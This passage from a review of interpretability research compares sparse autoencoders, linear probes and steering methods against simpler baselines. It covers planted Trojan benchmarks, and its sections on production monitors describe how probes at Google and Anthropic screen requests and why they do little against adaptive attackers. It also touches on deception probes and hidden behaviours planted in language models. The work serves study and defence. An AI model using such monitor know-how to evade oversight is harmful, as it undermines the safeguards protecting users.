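| **Total** | | | **−0.74** |

The three successes add 0.26 points and the seven failures subtract exactly 1, for a total of −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper "underperformed" his expectations, but the total is weaker evidence than it looks. His rule takes the number of predictions that came true, three, and subtracts the number he expected, 3.74, which is the sum of his probabilities. If the ten events were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about one point either way, and his own figures imply a one in three chance that none of the seven failed predictions would come true. The paper did what he thought most likely, and his rule gives a negative score to any paper that does only the things he thought likely.

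The paper's omissions are more telling. Casper had written beforehand that the first three results on his list would not show SAEs to be competitive with other techniques, and Anthropic's paper contained only those three. But the list does not test interpretability alone, since he also noted that the fine-tuning experiment and the one with unfamiliar inputs would not really be interpretability. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged a related gap, writing that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether their features faithfully captured the model's computations.

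Casper praised the paper's experiments but called the general approach "streetlight demos". He worried that Anthropic's interpretability work might be better explained as safety washing, which makes a company look concerned about safety without making AI much safer. Some readers thought this too harsh. One pointed out that somebody had to test whether SAEs worked on large models at all, and that independent researchers could not run that test, though they could run many of the missing ones.

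Traders on the Manifold market bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. An earlier copy of the page showed a 16% chance. In late May 2025 the market's creator presumed that researchers had fallen short and invited anyone to argue otherwise, and on 2 June the market resolved as "no". Three of the ten were already done, so a "yes" required five of the seven that Casper had thought unlikely. The market was small, and it would have resolved as "no" whether researchers had achieved none of those seven or four.

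Casper became more hopeful later in 2024. He sorted interpretability work into five tiers of rigour, from mere assertion through basic science, toy demonstrations and useful engineering to a net benefit for safety. He thought the field had barely reached useful engineering, through a study that drew new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to strong players. He also said he would bet on SAEs beating baselines at some practical task within a year, and forecasters then gave this a 63% chance. Google DeepMind's later result on harmful intent went against that expectation, because a simple baseline did better than SAEs.

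Casper also made eight new predictions, and this time he counted a success only if it was competitive with suitable existing methods. He gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour and no more than 20% to any of the others. A member of DeepMind's interpretability team objected that he had tied the predictions to the next big SAE paper from one of the leading companies. The team member said that DeepMind would publish a good result on one item in its own paper, so the score would depend on how researchers divided their work into papers, and suggested setting dates instead. The same objection applies to the May list. A comparison should cover everything a method has achieved by a certain date, because a single paper may be about something else.

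### Finding planted Trojans

Casper told Filan that benchmarks, standard tests for comparing tools, give clearer signals of progress than open-ended exploration, even if the signals are sometimes muddled. He co-developed one in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). The researchers planted 12 Trojans in an image classifier, so they knew which triggers the tools should reveal. In one, a small picture of a strawberry pasted onto a photograph of a red wolf made the network label it a goose. In another, a fork anywhere in the scene made the network label the image a cicada. The researchers then tested whether a tool's output helped people identify the trigger.

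The researchers evaluated two families of tools:

- Feature attribution tools, such as saliency maps, work on existing images. The researchers tried 16 of these tools, which struggled even with access to images that contained the triggers.
- Feature synthesis tools build new images that provoke a chosen response, so they need no example of the trigger. The seven that the researchers took from earlier work did better, and the team added two of its own.

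The best results were still modest. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which describes a contest using the same benchmark, reports that people in the original study picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They knew that a Trojan existed and that one of the options was correct, whereas somebody inspecting a real model would have neither advantage. Contestants had to submit ten images or captions for each Trojan, and one set a new record by modifying a method for designing adversarial patches, which are small pictures that fool a network when pasted onto an image.

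That method comes from research on attacking networks. Casper argues that such attacks are themselves interpretability tools, because anyone who can reliably fool a network has learned something about it. This is reasonable, but it means the benchmark's successes provide little evidence for tools that explain a network's internal steps, such as circuit analysis.

### Scoring dictionaries and circuits

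*SAEBench* (2025) collects tests for SAEs on language models. Templeton and colleagues had judged their SAEs largely by how well the SAEs rebuilt activations with few features, and acknowledged that this was only a proxy for what they cared about. *SAEBench* adds tests of what people might do with the features.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Core metrics | How few features the SAE uses, and how well the model still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation |
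| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier detects a property from only a few features |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over part of its job |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue |
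| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the features for one category leaves the other categories intact |
| RAVEL | Whether researchers can change one fact about a thing, such as a city's country, and leave its other facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether removing features deletes dangerous knowledge but keeps harmless knowledge |

*SAEBench* mainly found that better scores on the usual proxies did not reliably bring better results on the practical tests. One newer SAE design did slightly worse on the proxies but much better at keeping concepts apart. Researchers who had tuned their SAEs only for reconstruction had therefore been relying on a poor guide to usefulness. But *SAEBench* mainly compares SAEs with one another, and the best SAE may still be worse than a probe.

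Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared a wider range of methods on four tasks and five language models. In one track, methods compete to find the circuit for a task. The usual measure is faithfulness, or how much of the model's performance survives when only the circuit $C$ is working:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

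Here $m$ is a score on the task, $N$ is the whole network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component knocked out. If the whole network scores 0.9, the knocked-out network 0.1 and the circuit 0.7, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. Any method can reach high faithfulness by including nearly every component, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and takes the area under the resulting curve. This rewards methods that find the important components first. The best results came from attribution methods, which estimate how much each component affects the output, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to switch off.

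The other track tests how well methods can find where a model stores a causal variable, an intermediate value that it uses to compute its answer, such as whether an addition carries a one. Each method proposes a way to split an activation into features and picks out the ones that should hold the variable. Researchers then change those features and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant directions from labelled examples, did best. SAE features did no better than neurons, the raw numbers in the activation. DAS had an advantage over SAEs because its labels specified which variable to look for. The result against neurons counts more against SAEs, because neurons need no extra training and SAEs are supposed to improve on them.

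Mueller and colleagues concluded that the benchmark increased their confidence in the field's progress. An open contest later in 2025 partly supports this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in the circuit-finding track improved results by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. In the track on finding variables, methods that split up the activations with non-linear functions did substantially better. These gains show that researchers can now measure which of their methods finds a circuit or variable most precisely. Neither track compares these methods with prompting or fine-tuning, so the contest doesn't show whether finding a circuit or variable helps anyone make a model safer.

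### Sparse autoencoders against random dictionaries

The MIB result raises the possibility that an SAE can score well without having learned much about the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by training SAEs with part of each SAE frozen, or nearly frozen, at random values. The frozen-decoder version keeps its dictionary of directions random and trains only the rest of the SAE. The frozen-encoder version keeps the part that decides which features are active random. The soft-frozen decoder version can adjust its directions only slightly.

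The researchers replaced real activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the language model became at predicting text. They also measured how far its predictions moved, using the KL divergence,

$$D = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is the probability after the replacement. The value is zero when the predictions are identical. The two frozen versions did modestly worse than ordinary SAEs. The soft-frozen version closely matched fully trained SAEs of the standard type and sometimes beat them. On sparse probing with five features, the frozen versions trailed by only 3–8%.

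This is serious evidence against using such scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. If directions that started out random and barely moved do about as well, a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions mean anything. Trained SAEs may still have learned something, since they had a small lead in probing. The frozen versions were also not pure noise, because the parts that could learn had adapted to the random ones. An SAE that had found the model's real concepts should clearly beat a random dictionary on tasks that depend on having exactly the right direction, and researchers who want to defend SAEs need to show that gap.

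### The case against benchmarks

Some researchers doubt that benchmarks can help interpretability as much as they helped the rest of machine learning. Image classifiers can be scored by the share of photographs they label correctly, which can quickly eliminate bad ideas, but no such score exists for whether somebody has understood a network. To check an explanation of a model, researchers need to know what algorithm it learned, and they can be sure of that only if they forced the model to learn it. In that case, they can't be sure that it resembles a model anyone would use.

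The Trojan benchmark has this weakness. The researchers who ran the competition acknowledged that some real faults probably don't resemble Trojans, but defended the benchmark as a basic sanity check. Networks also don't always learn planted faults reliably. The strawberry patch worked 92% of the time, but the fork and three other everyday objects worked only 31–43% of the time, so a tool could miss one of these partly because the network had not fully learned it. Researchers who planted hidden behaviours in language models found that a tool's success depended heavily on the training method they used to plant them.

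Known answers are nevertheless the best protection against convincing but false explanations. In one study, researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor that engineers understand completely. The methods produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip works, and researchers could tell only because they had the chip's design to check against. A benchmark with planted answers is more informative when a tool fails than when it succeeds. A tool that can't find a fork in an image classifier is unlikely to find a hidden goal in a chatbot, but passing such an easy test is only weak evidence that it could. In *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a different kind of toy result, solving a problem that nobody else can solve, is valuable evidence that a method works, even if the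 problem itself doesn't matter.

Researchers can also game a benchmark, often unintentionally. Once a score determines which papers look successful, people adjust their methods to raise it, as they did with SAE reconstruction. The non-linear methods that did so well in the 2025 contest carry a similar risk, because a flexible enough function can do part of the model's computation itself, and the score then reflects the added function as well as the model. Running the method on a network with random weights would be a useful control here too, because if it still finds the variable, the method must be supplying it. By May 2026, researchers were also studying the benchmarks themselves, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

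The Trojan competition's organisers partly addressed gaming by planting four Trojans with secret triggers, in addition to the 12 they described to entrants. Contestants could not tune their tools to these four triggers in advance. They could search by any method, so an entrant who found the triggers by ordinary guesswork would have beaten every interpretability tool that missed them.

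## Detecting a known property, such as harmful intent

A company that runs a chatbot wants to know which requests come from people planning harm, and a safety researcher wants to know which of a model's statements are lies. Both can name the property in advance, so they can collect examples and train a detector on them. The detector computes a score from the activations the model produces while processing a text, and flags the text if the score is above a chosen threshold.

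Researchers mostly grade such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

### Building the two detectors

A researcher fits a linear probe to the activations of prompts labelled harmful or harmless. A prompt has one activation for every token at every layer, so the researcher first picks a layer, usually near the middle of the network, and reduces each prompt to a single activation, such as the one at its last token. After fitting the probe, the researcher chooses a threshold on held-out examples.

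A probe on SAE features starts with the same labelled prompts and the same activations. The researcher then passes each activation through the SAE's encoder, which turns a few thousand numbers into perhaps 131,000 feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Most features have nothing to do with harm, so the researcher ranks them by how much their average strength differs between the harmful prompts $T_1$ and the harmless prompts $T_0$:

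$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} f_i(x_j) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} f_i(x_j)\right|$$

The researcher keeps the $k$ features with the largest differences and fits weights only to those. With $k = 1$, the detector is a single feature.

The encoder computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks. Any advantage of an SAE probe must therefore come from limiting what the probe can learn. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, explained why they had expected such an advantage. A probe can learn the true signal, noise specific to the training examples, or spurious correlations that hold only for data of the same kind. Plenty of training data gets rid of the noise but not the spurious correlations. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly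 simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would have a feature, or a small cluster of features, for each. A probe limited to a handful of features would then choose these and have little capacity to learn noise or spurious correlations. The team did not expect it to beat a linear probe on familiar data, but thought it might do so on data from new sources.

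### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

The team tested this on Gemma 2 9B, Google's openly released language model with 9 billion parameters. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They made innocent versions of others, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained, so that a detector that reacted only to alarming words would fail.

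The probes were trained on 4,046 examples and checked on 1,014 similar ones. The harder test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that were not in the training data. Some of these prompts look dangerous but are harmless, and chatbots often refuse them by mistake.

| Detector | Data like the training set | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC 0.999 |
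| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| One SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training examples | Worse, though the best one came close in some cases |
| Linear probe on the activation as the SAE rebuilds it | 0.002 below the ordinary linear probe | 0.048 below the ordinary linear probe |

On unfamiliar data, the linear probe would misrank only about one pair in a thousand. Probes on SAE features did well on familiar data but worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The last row helps explain why. An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly, and the information it loses about harmful intent matters little on familiar data but more on unfamiliar data.

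The team suspected that its SAEs had missed features specific to chat because they were trained on ordinary text, so it fine-tuned them on conversations and also trained new ones from scratch. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap, and none of the other variations made a clear difference.

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Even if it is, the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or left some out of its dictionary. The dictionary may also represent spurious patterns as well as real ones, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the real ones. The team guessed that a mixture of these was responsible. Better training could improve a bad dictionary but wouldn't help if harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts, and the experiment could not distinguish these cases. The team also became less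 sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

Two facts count in the SAEs' favour. The linear probe was nearly perfect, so an SAE probe could at best have tied with it. The linear probe also benefited from the SAEs, which the researchers had used to clean the data. One of the SAE features that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A linear probe trained on the original data would presumably have learned to rely on the punctuation too.

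Another objection, from a reader of the post, is that human labels define a human concept, while an SAE learns without labels and may find the slightly different concept that the model itself uses. The SAE could then be right about the model and still score worse on the human labels. The reader suggested testing which method better predicts the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a better test of understanding, but a company looking for dangerous requests needs the human concept.

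Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. In December 2025, after the DeepMind team had cut back its SAE research, Smith and his co-authors wrote that their prediction about SAE probes "by and large seems to have been false".

### One hundred and thirteen datasets

Harmful intent might simply be a bad task for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) ran the comparison on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. It used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

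Their "quiver of arrows" method simulates a practitioner who tries five ordinary kinds of probe, with ten settings each, and keeps whichever does best on validation data. The researchers then add SAE probes to the choices and check whether the winner's score on fresh test data goes up. This prevents them from picking the best SAE after seeing the test results.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of the SAE probes |
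|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Selected for 14 of 113 datasets; the average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | Share of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Share of labels flipped at random, from 0 to 50% | No average gain |
| Unfamiliar data | Eight datasets with changes such as a new language or different names | Often worse than an ordinary linear probe |

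Validation data would have been a poor guide when labels were noisy or data was unfamiliar, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe.

SAEs seemed most likely to help when data was scarce. A safety team may have only ten examples of a rare behaviour, far too few to fit thousands of weights, so a short list of meaningful features ought to be useful. But on average SAE probes added nothing, even though the practitioner selected them for as many as 40 datasets in some settings.

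A feature with the right label can still fail as a detector. An SAE feature that seemed to stand for living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, its AUROC dropped to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Anyone who had seen only its English examples would have expected it to work in both languages.

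One result in favour of SAEs came from a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences. Its output often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. A panel of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature did considerably better than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels, because it had not been trained on them and so could not reproduce their errors. However, the linear probe could also be used to find the same mislabelled sentences, so finding the problem did not require an SAE.

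Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Anthropic's researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024. That study used a single dataset and gathered SAE features from every token of a prompt, rather than just the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues gathered features from every token on a sample of their own datasets, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baseline a comparable improvement, an attention probe that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily.

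The researchers had hoped for a different outcome. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Their findings were "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. They had made the weak-baseline error described in the previous section, even though they were looking out for it.

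Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs dating from October 2023 to December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. They also acknowledged that another group's modified SAE probe had beaten baselines on safety-related datasets, but that group had compared it only with probes that read a single token.

### A deployed SAE probe

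The strongest case for SAE probes is a product described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). It detects personal information, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so this is a vendor's account of its own work.

Goodfire could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so it trained every detector on messages written by language models and tested it on Rakuten's real messages in English and Japanese. The detectors classified each token using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the main model. The main measure was recall, the share of pieces of personal information that a detector finds.

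SAE probes outperformed probes on raw activations, including attention probes, and the gap was largest on real data. This surprised Goodfire, which suggested several possible reasons. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies, its SAE had a smaller dictionary relative to the size of the activation, and Llama does not officially support Japanese. On English data alone, the SAE probes had no advantage.

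The strongest simple baseline was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the same task. It matched the SAE probes when a detector had to mark each item's exact boundaries and beat them when marking half of the item was enough. Goodfire grants that fine-tuning suits some contexts better, but argues that a company already running a second model can add new probes with almost no extra compute and without affecting the existing ones.

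Goodfire's other headline figures are about probing rather than SAEs. Its probe cost 10 to 500 times less than asking a large model to judge each message, but probes on raw activations offer the same saving. Llama's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 51% with prompting alone to 96% with the probe. Notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two Goodfire employees, list personal information among the detection tasks on which SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. The Rakuten result therefore shows that SAE probes can do better when the data changes a lot, but it doesn't show when to expect that.

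### Rare harms and false alarms

An AUROC does not depend on how common harmful requests are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks caught about 91.4% of short attack prompts and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. On a test set with equal numbers of each, more than 99% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. The table applies the same two rates to a million requests, using lower, hypothetical shares of harmful requests.

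| Harmful requests | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 457,100 | 3,500 | 99.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,142 | 6,930 | 56.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 914 | 6,993 | 11.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 6,999 | 1.3% |

The detector is the same in every row. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, it raises about 77 false alarms for every real one, and a company that blocked every flagged request would mostly block programmers. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 0.7% to about 0.009%.

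A remedy with fewer drawbacks is to have a second detector check the alarms. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model prompted to act as a judge, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts and also caught 91.4% of attacks. If its mistakes were independent of the probe's, checking the 7,090 alarms in the last row would leave about 84 real attacks and 21 false alarms, so 80% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Missed attacks would rise from 9 to 16. In practice, two detectors often make mistakes on the same prompts, so the real gain would be smaller.

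### Probes as cheap monitors

Companies now run probes this way. The model has already computed the activations while reading the request, so a probe adds only a little arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

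The Google DeepMind researchers found that a plain linear probe was not good enough for Gemini. They trained probes on short prompts because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. Probes that averaged their scores over all tokens then did badly on prompts of several hundred thousand tokens, because a short harmful passage barely changes such an average. The probe they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

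| Detector | Error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 3.71% |
| Plain linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% |

Kramár and colleagues measure error as a weighted average over nine test sets. They count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack because real attacks are very rare. They write that one variant of their probe outperforms every language model they tested, but in their main results its error of 2.50% beats only Flash Lite's. They have a stronger case that the selected probe comes close to the larger models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

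They did better still with a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to Flash. The cascade used Flash on fewer than 10% of requests and made fewer errors than Flash alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Google has put probes based on this work into the versions of Gemini that people use. But the researchers warn that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

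Anthropic's system looks for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier. Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment for a month from 1 December 2025, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms would therefore have ended in a refusal, roughly as expected from the base rates. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed for a single classifier to read every exchange.

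This probe was still linear, but the researchers trained it differently. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm, and used a training rule that gives more weight to the passages where the probe is most confident of harm. On about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, it nearly matched the Haiku classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Adding the probe to the Haiku classifier improved results more than adding a second, smaller language model did, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with Haiku's. The activations therefore provided some evidence that the text-based classifiers had not.

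### Who gets credit for probes

A plain probe detects a property without explaining how the model computes or uses it, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues still include probes in their review of the field.

People often use the term "mechanistic interpretability" more loosely than its definition. In a forum exchange, *What did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, one writer called it perverse to apply the term to probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms. Someone replied that people do, and linked to the posters from a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Probes can also be classed as representation engineering. Andy Zou, who helped develop that approach, counts probes among its methods for reading a model, although he adds that ordinary linear probes often generalise poorly and are ineffective for controlling a model.

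The development of linear probes did not depend on circuit tracing. As Kramár and colleagues note, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, four years before Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*. Google and Anthropic later improved their probes with better ways to combine tokens, better training rules and, in one case, an automated search by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs. None of these improvements required working out what the probe's direction meant or which circuit produced it.

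Interpretability researchers deserve some of the credit. Hoagy Cunningham, a joint first author of Anthropic's paper, led one of the 2023 studies that brought SAEs to language models, and Neel Nanda worked on both the negative SAE results and Gemini's probes. The DeepMind team lists low-compute monitoring with probes among the tasks interpretability researchers are well placed to do. It says its broader programme isn't really mechanistic interpretability and that the label doesn't matter. The label matters somewhat for funding decisions, because money for training SAEs or tracing circuits would not have paid for these monitors.

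Google's probe is also nonlinear, with a small neural network and several attention heads of its own. *Linear vs Non-Linear Probes for Interpretability* argues that a positive result from a more flexible probe is weaker evidence about the model and stronger evidence about the probe. This limitation is acceptable for a company blocking cyberattacks, but not for a scientist trying to learn how Gemini represents malice.

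Plain probes therefore compete with SAEs as detectors, and have beaten them in most careful comparisons. They don't compete with circuit tracing, which aims to explain a model. Their success is good evidence that reading activations is useful for safety, but little evidence either way on whether anyone needs to understand them.

Probes need labels that isolate the property, and these can be hard to get. In the discussion of DeepMind's results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks gave the example of distinguishing a model that reports what it thinks is true from one that reports what its user thinks is true. When the model and its user agree, both kinds of model give the same answer, so labelled answers can't separate them. Marks thinks interpretability could help here. In earlier work, he and his colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any data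 that isolated gender. But a simple technique that deleted words also did well on that task, which made him less confident that his method would work on harder ones.

Validating deception probes raises the same problem. Boxo argues in a short post that practical tools of this kind postpone the work of understanding a model until someone has to validate them. An expert can usually tell from a request whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. But to label a false statement as a lie, someone has to know whether the model had the right answer and gave the wrong one anyway, and the transcript alone may not be enough to tell.

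## Steering and editing a model's behaviour

Developers often want to remove an unwanted behaviour from a model, or add a new one, without damaging the rest of the model. The ordinary methods are prompting, which puts an instruction in front of the user's request, and fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers offer two alternatives. Steering changes the model's activations while it runs, and editing changes the weights where researchers believe the relevant information is stored.

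To steer with an SAE, a researcher chooses a feature $i$ and replaces its strength $f_i(x)$ with a number $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

A large $\alpha$ amplifies the concept, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the feature's contribution, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Some researchers add a multiple of $d_i$ instead.

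### Scoring a steered model

A steered model can fail by ignoring the concept, by ignoring the user or by writing gibberish. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had a language model grade each response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept ($c$), whether it relates to the instruction ($r$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). They combined the grades with a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

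The score is 0 if any grade is 0, so a method can't make up for nonsense by mentioning the concept often.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published examples of responses they graded this way. They amplified a feature for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. The model wrote a guide to Beijing. This scored 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so 0 overall. With a feature for alcohol amplified, they asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking, which scored 1.5 overall.

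The judge's grades are rough. It gave full marks for following the instruction to a list of dinosaur names, when the request was for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. It was too harsh in another case, where a feature for physical training made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy" and the judge gave it 0 for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen compared the judge with a small group of Danish students and found no clear evidence that it favoured one steering method over another, but they thought a larger study might still be worthwhile.

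Averaging can also hide failures. Suppose the model answers the Montgomery question twice, first with the guide to Beijing and then with a perfect guide to Montgomery that never mentions China. Both answers fail, so the average score should be 0. But if a researcher averages each grade before combining them, the model gets 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 1.5 for fluency, which gives 1.125, higher than any method's average in *AxBench*. Averaging over many concepts can also hide where a method works. A method that steers perfectly for one concept in 12 and fails for the other 11 scores 0.17, the same as a method that is slightly useful for every concept. The difference matters to an engineer because the first method is valuable if someone can tell in advance which concepts work.

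None of these grades measures side effects outside the response. A steered model could write a fluent answer about baseball but be worse at arithmetic, and only a separate arithmetic test would reveal it.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues steered two chat models that Google released in 2024, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, at two layers each. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts from the automatically written labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues these features. A language model wrote examples that expressed each concept. Methods that needed training data had 144 examples per concept, half of which did not express it.

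The researchers then gave the steered model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and reported the score on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction telling the model to include the concept.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
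|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns edits to activations) | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction per concept) | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
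| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting does not act on a particular layer, and its scores differ between the layer columns for the same model because each column uses its own set of concepts.

SAE features scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. Difference in means, a simple steering vector also used in representation engineering, scored somewhat higher than SAEs and beat them on about 60% of concepts, but it was still far below prompting. Prompting also improved sharply on the larger model, while steering methods did not. Raising the steering strength made every method worse at following instructions.

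A direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily make the model express it. Wu and colleagues tested each method on both detection and steering, using the same concepts. Surprisingly, the linear probe was among the worst at steering even though it was among the best detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.940. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

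The test favoured SAEs in some ways. Every concept came from an SAE's own dictionary, and the researchers tuned the strength of each steering method, whereas the prompt had no strength to tune. But the labels put SAEs at a disadvantage. Neuronpedia's labels often describe individual words rather than broader ideas, so a feature could steer well and still fail because its label was wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that this explains at least part of the poor result. For the smaller model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version from before chat training. ReFT-r1, the only steering method that came close to fine-tuning, was their own method.

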